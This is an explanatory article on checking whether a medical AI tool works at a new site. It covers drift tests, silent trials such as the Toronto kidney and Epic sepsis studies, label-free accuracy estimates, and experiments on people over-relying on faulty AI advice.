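*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone-based camera in Liberia whose software works offline and takes about five seconds per image. The software found 10 of the 11 people who had disease that needed referral and at least one gradable eye. But of the 1,589 adults enrolled, staff could not get a good enough image from 232 because of conditions such as dense cataracts, and another 159 had no gradable eye, about 25% in total. Among the 80 people with known diabetes who remained after the first exclusion, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye, so the people at most risk were less likely than the others to get a usable result.

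Sam and colleagues referred 739 people to an eye clinic because of unreadable images or other findings, and only 218 attended. If alarms led the invented mobile clinic to send 11 patients a day to a hospital, and they attended at the same rate, about eight of them would not be examined there. An on-site sputum test or a remote reading by a radiologist would spare patients the extra journey.

Published accuracy figures often omit patients whose images can't be graded. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* reviewed 31 external tests of software that was named or had a stated developer, and most excluded ungradable images. An operator should therefore ask for the refusal rate as well as the sensitivity. Use is expanding in Thailand, where Google (2025) announced a partnership with Perceptra to offer the screening to one million underserved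 people.

### Comparing whole batches

Counting alarms throws away information, because an X-ray just below the threshold counts the same as one far below it. Even if every clinic X-ray were slightly more unusual than the hospital ones, few might cross the threshold. A two-sample test compares all the scores from one site with all those from another. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution.

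A permutation test is one way to check whether two sites differ. Suppose a clinic has detector scores for 200 of its own X-rays and 200 hospital X-rays, and calculates the difference between the two averages. A computer then shuffles the 400 scores, splits them into two groups of 200 and recalculates the difference. It does this 9,999 times. If only 20 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (20 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or about 0.2%, and the sites probably differ. The clinic needs the hospital's scores, but the manufacturer could supply them without releasing any images.

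A small difference can produce a low p-value if there are enough patients. If the clinic's alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, nobody will notice among 40 patients. Among 10,000 patients, there would be 600 alarms instead of 500, which is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, although such a small change may not affect anyone's diagnosis. Leest and colleagues cite practitioners' reports that two-sample tests raise too many alerts unless someone uses domain knowledge to set the thresholds.

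### Checking every day

An ordinary test limits the chance of a false signal for a single check only. If the clinic applies the six-alarm rule every day, it has about a 50% chance of at least one false signal in 50 working days, even if the alarm rate stays at 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem, however often people check.

Many of them work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The clinic starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each alarm, it multiplies the stake by 0.275 / 0.05 = 5.5, the ratio of the alarm rate it fears to the home rate. After each X-ray without an alarm, it multiplies the stake by 0.725 / 0.95, or about 0.763. If the true rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5.5 + 0.95 × 0.763 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. In that case, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 is at most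 1%, however often the clinic checks. The clinic can investigate when the stake reaches 100.

After a day with 11 alarms, the stake would be about 55,000. After a first day with six alarms, it would be only 2.8, so the test requires more evidence than the daily rule does. The extra evidence is needed because the test can be checked every day.

The simple version can be slow to detect a change that begins after months of normal days. A normal day with two alarms shrinks the stake to about 0.001, and after months of normal days the stake is so much smaller that it would take a long time to recover. Methods for detecting late changes therefore restart the bet regularly, but they usually limit how often false signals occur, not the chance of ever having one. The 1% guarantee also fails if the true home rate is higher than 5%.

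### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

The tests above also respond to harmless changes, such as a new machine whose images look different but are just as easy for the tool to read. Some recent methods are designed to raise an alarm only when errors increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a sequential test to estimates of the model's average error since deployment. The test raises an alarm when that average appears to exceed the original error by too much, and limits the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred.

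Errors are hard to estimate when correct answers are scarce. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes several approaches. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a separate model to estimate errors and monitor its estimates in place of the true error. The method of Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and reports more serious shifts, which it diagnoses as extreme covariate shift or concept shift.

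For models that make predictions from tables of data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) combines a test for whether the inputs have changed with a check for a drop in the model's confidence. The combined detector raises an alarm only if both do. On datasets with a harmless shift, it raised no alarm 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the shift test alone. Detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%.

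Results vary widely around these averages. With a harmless shift, the rate of correct silence rose from 0% to 100% on hospital readmission data but reached only 62% on credit default data. For one harmful shift, the combination raised an alarm only 37% of the time because one of its two signals often missed the shift. Requiring both signals to fire can remove false alarms, but it can't detect a harmful shift that either signal misses.

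These methods would be more useful to a clinic than a plain alarm count, but they rely on a relationship between errors and something measurable, and that relationship may not hold at a new site. A model trained to estimate errors at the hospitals may be wrong about errors at the clinic, and tracking the tool's confidence won't catch errors it makes with high confidence. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* also points out that the earlier methods don't connect a detection to any response. Naveed and colleagues found a similar gap in monitoring generally, where software does much of the detection but people still do much of the investigation and response.

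### What a normal count leaves open

A high alarm count is good evidence that the site differs, but a normal count gives little assurance that the tool is safe there. At the clinic, for example, most of the tool's flags are false because prevalence is lower, but every X-ray could still resemble hundreds in the training data, in which case the detector would not raise more alarms.

The tool's own flags give a second count with no extra work. It would flag about 11 of 40 patients at the hospitals' prevalence and about six at the clinic's. A lasting drop like this would tell the operator that something had changed but not why, since lower prevalence and lower sensitivity both reduce the number of flags. The count can also hide a serious failure. If sensitivity at the clinic were 50% instead of 92%, the tool would still flag between five and six patients a day, because most flags there are false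 alarms on healthy people. A few weeks of flags would not be enough to distinguish 50% sensitivity from 92%.

Early tuberculosis is similarly hard to detect. An X-ray with faint signs of disease looks much like the many X-rays of healthy people in the training data, so the detector may raise no alarm for the very patients whose disease the tool misses.

Any test that uses only the X-rays can miss concept shift. If the distribution of images, P(X), is the same at two sites, such a test behaves identically at both, even if P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the image, differs greatly. Leest and colleagues make the same point when they describe what changes as a hidden variable. Scars from past tuberculosis can cause this problem, because the X-ray looks familiar and only a sputum test can show whether the disease is active.

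## Testing the system on local cases before relying on it

A comparison with sputum results can show how often the tool is right at the clinic, which a count of alarms cannot. The safest way to make that comparison is a silent trial, in which staff run the system on local cases, keep its output out of every decision, and later compare it with the truth. Some hospitals call this a shadow trial or shadow mode. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in medical AI.

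Testing a model silently, with its outputs hidden from clinicians, protects patients from an untested tool and keeps the model from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* points out that a model that influences the outcomes it predicts can appear to get worse while its performance is stable. For example, if an alarm leads a doctor to treat someone early and the illness never develops, the alarm will count as false.

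### Running a silent trial

The hypothetical clinic would include every patient who arrives during the trial. If staff chose the cases, they might leave out blurred images and people who are hard to position, the cases most likely to cause trouble. The clinic would also have to keep the software version and threshold the same throughout, because a change halfway would split the trial into two half-sized ones.

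Everyone then gives a sputum sample, including the people the tool didn't flag, so that the study can find the cases it missed. Laboratory staff shouldn't see the tool's scores. The study could instead test all flagged patients and a random quarter of the others, counting each case found in that quarter as four. For 600 patients, this would take about 222 tests instead of 600. But a tool with 92% sensitivity would miss only two or three people among the 600, so the sensitivity estimate could depend on whether one of them happened to be in the quarter.

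The clinic should write down its pass mark before it sees any results, and sensitivity alone is not enough. At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, researchers recorded its predictions for new patients while clinicians treated those patients without seeing the predictions. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney, so its specificity was 0%, but its sensitivity was 100% and it would have passed any test of sensitivity alone.

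The clinic therefore needs a limit for specificity too, say 80%. Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because about 570 of the 600 patients would be free of tuberculosis, enough to estimate a specificity of 88% to within about three percentage points.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the new patients' ages, or which kidney was affected, had caused the failure, but giving the model that information barely helped. The main cause was a difference in file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Probably no one would have listed the file format as an operating condition, but the trial exposed the problem because it tested every step from the scanner to the score.

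After this repair, the researchers retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, where the AUROC was about 0.91. They needed new patients because they had used the first group to find and fix the fault. The clinic would also need new patients if it changed the threshold after seeing its results. It can't repeat a failed trial until the tool passes, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

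Finally, staff look at subgroups, which they should also choose in advance. In the second Toronto trial, sensitivity to obstructed kidneys, the kind that needs surgery, was above 90% for both sexes and for every type of ultrasound machine. But the 100% figure for girls came from only six obstructed kidneys. Detecting all six shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least 61%. One postal area had no obstructed kidneys, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity there. The trial's 75 obstructed kidneys also provide less evidence than 75 independent cases would, because they came from repeated scans of 28 children, and a model that misreads one scan of a child may well misread the next.

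### How many patients the clinic needs

The invented tool's assurance argument requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. A tool with exactly 85% sensitivity would detect all of n people with tuberculosis with probability 0.85^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 19, where it is 4.6%. A less sensitive tool would be even less likely to detect all 19. If the tool misses none of the 19, the clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 85%.

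Allowing one miss makes it easier to pass by luck, so the test needs more cases. With 30 people, the chance of at most one miss is

0.85^30 + 30 × 0.15 × 0.85^29 = 4.8%.

At 5% prevalence, the clinic would need to see about 380 patients to find 19 with tuberculosis, and about 600 to find 30. It sees 40 patients a day, so these trials would last roughly 10 and 15 days on average, though the 10-day trial could easily run two days longer or shorter.

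The table adds a much larger trial and gives each test's chance of passing tools of different quality.

| People with tuberculosis | Misses allowed | Patients | Clinic days | Passes if sensitivity is 85% | Passes if it is 92% | Passes if it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 380 | 10 | 4.6% | 21% | 68% |
| 30 | 1 | 600 | 15 | 4.8% | 30% | 88% |
| 135 | 13 | 2,700 | 68 | 4.6% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

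A tool that kept its hospital sensitivity of 92% would fail the shortest test about four times out of five, so failing is weak evidence that a tool is unsafe. If a tool misses 2 of 19 cases, its measured sensitivity is 89%, which is above the requirement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%. The claim remains uncertain, so the clinic has to collect more evidence or find a use that doesn't depend on the claim. The trial would have to last more than three months to give a tool with 92% sensitivity a good chance of passing.

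Small trials are much better at catching large failures than slight ones. The clinic could agree to stop using the tool if it misses four or more of the first ten people with tuberculosis. The trial would take about a week. This rule would stop a tool with 50% sensitivity 83% of the time, and one with 92% sensitivity only 0.6% of the time. But it would stop a tool with 80% sensitivity, which is also below the requirement, only 12% of the time.

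The problem is worse for subgroups. If 12 of the 30 people with tuberculosis are over 60 and the tool catches all 12, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the tool's sensitivity in that age group is at least 78%.

### Getting more evidence from fewer local patients

One remedy is to add people already known to have tuberculosis to the sample. The clinic could take its portable machine to a district hospital and X-ray 135 patients with confirmed disease, which might take days instead of months. But the clinic would have to assume that these patients are as easy to diagnose as its own. Suppose sensitivity is 92% for advanced disease and 70% for early disease, as in an earlier example. If 90% of the hospital patients have advanced disease, measured sensitivity will be about 90%, but if half the clinic's own cases are early, its sensitivity there will be 81%.

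An enriched sample also distorts the share of flagged patients who are ill. For the hypothetical tool, this share would be 88% in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, compared with 29% at the clinic. The clinic has to calculate the share using its own prevalence.

Several sites can also pool their results. Five similar clinics could find 135 cases between them in about 14 days. Pooling assumes the tool works about equally well at each site. If sensitivity were 92% at four clinics and 70% at the fifth, the average would be 87.6%, and patients at the fifth clinic would be using a tool that fails the requirement. Reporting each site's results separately helps, although 27 cases per site can reveal only a large difference.

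A third option is to borrow strength from the developers' test by counting each earlier case as a fraction of a local one. Suppose the hospital test included 200 people with tuberculosis, of whom the tool missed 16, and the clinic's own trial has 2 misses among 19. If the analyst starts by treating all sensitivities as equally likely, the probability that sensitivity is at least 85% depends heavily on the weight given to the hospital cases:

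| Weight of each hospital case | Probability that sensitivity at the clinic is at least 85% |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One-eighth of a local case | 83% |
| The same as a local case | More than 99% |

The weight reflects how similar the analyst thinks the hospital and clinic are, but that similarity is what is in doubt. Borrowing earlier evidence is easier to defend when it comes from another mobile clinic with the same machine. The clinic should choose the weight before the trial and report how the conclusion changes with other weights.

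### The Epic sepsis model

Even very large samples can give different results in different hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published a test of Epic's sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold tested, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find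 one case.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore score well by recognizing sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded alerts issued after a clinician had intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

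Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one system and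 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

These differences make pooling risky. If all four systems had adopted the threshold of 37, the one that needed 14 would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. All four had also tuned the model locally beforehand, so the study can't show how well the model works without tuning.

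Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version while staff were using it, rather than in a silent trial, because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals switched to the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

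Another group did manage a silent trial of the second version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 past visits to Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They then ran it on 198,494 new visits without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis:

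| Definition of sepsis | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital chose its definition of sepsis after seeing this table, it could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. The timing of predictions also matters, because a prediction can give a clinician new information only if the clinician doesn't already suspect sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before a clinician had ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that the clinician suspected sepsis.

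A sample of nearly 200,000 visits can also include very few relevant cases from some types of hospital. The health system's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small and remote hospitals, had 11,215 of the visits. Only 19 of those met the SEP-1 definition over more than five months.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Because correct answers are slow and expensive to collect, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a system's performance without them. Leest and colleagues include these methods, known as performance estimation, in their survey of monitoring. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing answers.

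Many rely on the model's own probabilities. If the tool gives 100 X-rays a 70% probability of tuberculosis, and its probabilities are accurate, about 70 of those patients are ill. Adding up the probabilities p therefore estimates the number of sick people, and sensitivity is roughly

(sum of p over flagged patients) / (sum of p over all patients).

The probabilities have to be accurate at the new site, and lower prevalence alone can make them inaccurate. For example, a simplified tool might give clinic patients the same probabilities of being ill as hospital patients, 66% if flagged and 2.2% if not. If it flags 160 of 1,000 clinic patients, the formula estimates that 124 are ill and that the tool catches 85% of them, when in fact 50 are ill and it catches 92%.

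The error in this example is at least on the cautious side. Now suppose half the clinic's cases are early and true sensitivity falls to 81%. The tool flags five or six fewer people per 1,000, but the estimate falls only from 85% to 84%. The tool gives a low probability of disease to the patients it misses, so the formula counts nearly all of them as healthy.

If the clinic knew its disease prevalence, it could adjust the tool's probabilities accordingly. That would fix the first error but not the second, because the tool would still treat early disease as a sign of health.

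Importance weighting estimates accuracy at a new site from the hospital test results, without using the tool's probabilities. Suppose the tool gave the right answer for 90% of hospital patients under 60 and 80% of those over 60. If 20% of the hospital patients were over 60, the tool's overall accuracy there was 88%. At a clinic where 40% of patients are over 60, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%. This estimate works if age is the only relevant difference between the sites. The method can't reveal a problem with the portable machine, and it gives no figure for teenagers because the hospitals tested none.

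A clinic could also run a second tool on the same X-rays. When the two disagree about whether a patient has tuberculosis, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of patients, their error rates add up to at least 10%. But agreement is only weak evidence that both are right, because two tools trained on similar images may both miss early disease.

Like the tests that use only X-rays, all these methods can miss concept shift, such as a higher share of lung shadows that are old scars. Accuracy estimates made without the right answers can still help the clinic decide where to look first. If weighting suggests poor accuracy among older patients, the clinic can recruit more of them for its silent trial.

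### Guidance on local testing and how many hospitals do it

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice with health organizations and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they are willing to tune or validate it on a sample that represents the place of use. It also advises hospitals to keep testing afterwards, and to test more often when a tool influences clinical decisions. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, includes the instruction "test on local data".

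The advice on testing gives no sample size or pass mark. The Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first health network to earn it in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certificate covers how an organization manages AI and does not validate individual products. A clinic therefore can't treat another hospital's certificate as evidence that a tool works.

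A National Health Service project in Britain first ran its chest X-ray software in shadow mode, following guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the team used the results of this local trial to choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case for the site.

Silent trials still have no formal guidelines. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the truth at the site. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI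 use in medicine* (2026).

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias locally, Healthcare Dive and MedTech Dive reported. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do both.

By 2024, the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%, according to ASTP's *Hospital trends use evaluation and governance predictive AI 2023 2024* (2025), a US government brief. Healthcare Dive reported that 82% of those hospitals evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after introducing a model. The earlier figure of 61% counted only accuracy tests on a hospital's own data, so the rise to 82% may not mean that local testing became more common. A hospital could also count as evaluating its models if it had checked only some of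 them, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most.

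## Whether people notice unaided that a system is failing

A silent trial hides the tool's output from staff, so it can't show how they would respond to a wrong answer. An assurance argument may depend on that response if it counts a human check among the safeguards. The check does little good if staff show what researchers call over-reliance, which means following the tool's output when it is wrong. The argument then assumes that staff will notice errors, and an operator should ask what evidence supports that assumption. In most of the experiments below, participants had to work out for themselves when the inputs were beyond what the system could handle.

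### Young defendants and short biographies

People might be better than a model at spotting trouble in cases unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this on three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. In two, participants read seven facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, then predicted either whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or whether they would reoffend within two years. The models had trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger ones were unfamiliar. In the third, participants guessed which of five professions an online biography described, and biographies shorter than 281 characters were unfamiliar to the model. Leaving one kind of case out of training creates covariate shift, which is also the subject of Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*.

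For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The researchers randomly divided the workers into six groups. One group never saw the AI's predictions, two saw them only during training, and three saw them with every case. The table gives the accuracy of the AI alone and of the group that never saw its predictions.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, familiar | People, unfamiliar |
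|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the release task, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones, whether or not they saw the predictions. Those who never saw them could agree with the AI only by independently giving the same answer, so the drop doesn't show that people noticed the problem. Agreeing with a wrong prediction means making the same mistake, so the drop shows that people and the AI shared fewer mistakes about young defendants. People who saw the predictions also agreed less often with the correct ones about young defendants, so they weren't simply picking out the errors.

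The reoffending task provides even weaker evidence that people noticed the system was failing. Agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in only three of the six groups, and two of those three saw no predictions while judging the cases.

In the biography task, by contrast, participants who saw the predictions followed wrong ones about as often for short biographies as for long ones, and most groups agreed with correct predictions more often for short biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people trust their own judgment about professions and turn to the AI when a text is too short to judge. But people working alone were right more often on short biographies than on long ones, so they needed less help with the short ones.

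Seeing the AI's answer had a more consistent effect than unfamiliarity did. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, people who saw live predictions generally gave the same wrong answers as the AI more often than people who worked without it. No group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. The participants were not judges or parole officers, and people who know the work might do better.

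### Judging a model by how often it agrees

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who can't see whether a model is right judge it by how much it agrees with them when they are confident.

In one experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them which answers were correct. In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 cases, although most people had been wrong on six of them.

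The researchers set the models' predictions so that agreement varied while accuracy stayed at 70%, or 14 of 20 cases. One group's model always gave the majority's answer, so it was right on 14 cases and wrong on six. A second group's model gave the majority's answer on 14 cases. The third group's model gave it on only eight, and was right on those eight and on the six that the majority got wrong.

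Everyone then saw identical predictions on ten harder cases. When the model's prediction differed from their own answer, people whose model had always matched the majority were more likely to switch to the prediction than people whose model had rarely matched the majority, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more likely to end up with the model's answer when it was wrong, and they rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable. Yet on the first 20 cases, the model that always matched the majority could not have corrected any of the majority's six mistakes, while the other model could have corrected all of them.

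At the invented clinic, this habit would lead staff to favor a tool that misses the same things they do. A nurse who dismisses faint shadows will usually agree with a tool that misses early tuberculosis, and may come to trust it more. The same nurse would think that a tool that catches early disease was raising false alarms.

Telling people a model's accuracy can stop them from relying on it according to how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Participants then relied more on the model with the higher accuracy, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect on reliance. However, people still rated an 80% accurate model as more competent if it had agreed with them more often.

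This is a good reason to show staff the results of a local trial and to be careful with the manufacturer's figures. If the clinic tells its nurses that the tool has a sensitivity of 92%, they may stop paying attention to disagreements, even though that figure comes from the hospitals.

Staff may not react even to glaring errors. In a further experiment with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied how confident participants were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. They analyzed 308 of the participants, to keep the level of agreement similar across groups. Disagreements on cases that people felt sure of reduced their reliance on the model if they had also felt sure of the cases on which they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had felt unsure of those cases.

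### What the clinic's staff would see

Clinic staff could not judge the tool's accuracy well from everyday experience, without measuring it. The clinic sees 200 patients in a five-day week, of whom about ten have tuberculosis. If the tool's sensitivity there were 50% instead of 92%, it would miss about five of those ten instead of one. Unflagged patients get no sputum test, so nobody would learn of the misses.

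The only trace of the failure is in the results for flagged patients, where positive sputum tests fall from about nine a week to five. Staff may get those results days after the patients have left. Even a tool that kept its sensitivity of 92% would produce five or fewer positives in about one week out of ten, so staff could reasonably attribute a low count to luck or to a healthier village.

The tool's output gives people little help in noticing a failure. A misleading X-ray gets a score in the same format as any other. Gutbrod and colleagues found that a model can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, so the score may even be high.

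### When good advice turns bad

A tool can also work well at first and get worse later, after staff have learned to rely on it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalyzed five public experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In one of them, 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. After 20 of the 30 trials, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

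In the group whose advice got worse, the share of final moves that were advantageous changed as follows.

| Trials | Advantageous final moves |
|---|---|
| 11–20, before the change | 69.6% |
| 21–25, just after the change | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% |

The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not worsen as much, so harder chess problems alone don't explain the decline. A score of 20.8% is about what someone would get by following all the advice when a fifth of it is right.

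The partial recovery suggests that some people adapted. But only four of the 48 people in this group whose earlier scores were high enough for the comparison got back to 90% of their earlier level by the last five trials. More might have recovered with more time, since the experiment ended after ten trials with bad advice. But a change from mostly right to mostly wrong advice should be unusually easy to notice. Staff would have much less evidence of a problem if a tool's sensitivity fell from 92% to 80% after a software update.

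Following the advice in the early trials was sensible because most of it was good. The habit became harmful when the advice changed, and people had to discover this for themselves. Experiments like this may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since making many quick decisions in a row with little at stake could encourage participants to go along with the advice.

### Whether expertise protects people

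Participants in many of these experiments had no special knowledge of the task, and professionals might catch errors that lay people miss. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports tests of AI assistance on people with clinical training. Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the results for general readers.

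In this study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and the researchers scored them on whether they were more concerned about emergency patients than about the others. Participants worked with no AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both.

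Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes, which one might expect to help people check the percentage, made no significant difference.

The nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. Without AI, nurses easily handled routine cases that the algorithm struggled with, so they had the knowledge to catch its errors. But they didn't reliably use that knowledge. When the same cases came with misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

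These percentages describe the extremes of the tool's effect, not the average. Morey and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong measure for safety-critical work because frequent small benefits can hide rare disasters. They also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. However, their study is weak evidence about experienced nurses, since only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed.

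Two of the experiments that Shaoshan Liu reanalyzed provide better evidence about experienced professionals. In one, 244 lay people judged art. In the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases. Each person made 24 judgments, and the AI's advice was wrong on five.

| | Lay people, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
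| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Switched from a wrong answer after correct advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points among the lay people and about 7 among the professionals. But the professionals also rarely changed a wrong answer when the AI was right, so they may have been less willing to change their minds rather than better at telling good advice from bad. The two groups also did different tasks, so the gap may not be due to expertise.

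The lay art judges who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A health service that measured only how well staff resisted bad advice could therefore reward them for ignoring the tool. The invented clinic would then lose most of the tool's benefit.

Knowing about machine learning doesn't reliably stop people from trusting a failing system either. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) tested 175 adults with five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning. People at every level followed wrong recommendations, even though participants could usually do the task correctly without help and had information showing that the system's confidence was very low.

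### Testing the staff together with the tool

An operator can measure how staff respond to errors instead of guessing from their qualifications. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and the AI together on cases where the AI does well, struggles or fails, and reporting results separately for each kind of case.

A clinic's own trial may contain too few errors to test whether clinicians notice them. With 92% sensitivity, the hypothetical tool would miss only one or two of 19 people with tuberculosis. The developers would have more errors to use, such as the 16 cases missed in the hospital test. They could mix those X-rays with ones that the tool read correctly and ask the clinicians who will use the tool to judge each patient before and after seeing its score.

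It is important to record people's judgments before they see the AI's output, because low final accuracy may have nothing to do with the AI. In another of the reanalyzed experiments, 258 people planned trips with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong, average final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across versions of the task, but most of this variation was already present in people's first answers. Across all versions, average accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% after people saw the wrong advice.

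Such a test would probably make staff look more careful than they are, because they would know that someone was checking their answers and would see many more errors in an hour than in a normal month. If they still followed most of the tool's mistakes, they could not serve as a safeguard in the assurance argument.

### Training people to notice

Training might make people reliable checkers even if qualifications and experience don't. One option is to teach staff how machine learning works and where it tends to fail, a kind of lesson that Chiang and Yin (2022) studied in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. The results of *Misplaced Trust* are a reason not to expect too much from general knowledge, although the participants with expertise in that experiment had not recently taken a course on the system's weaknesses.

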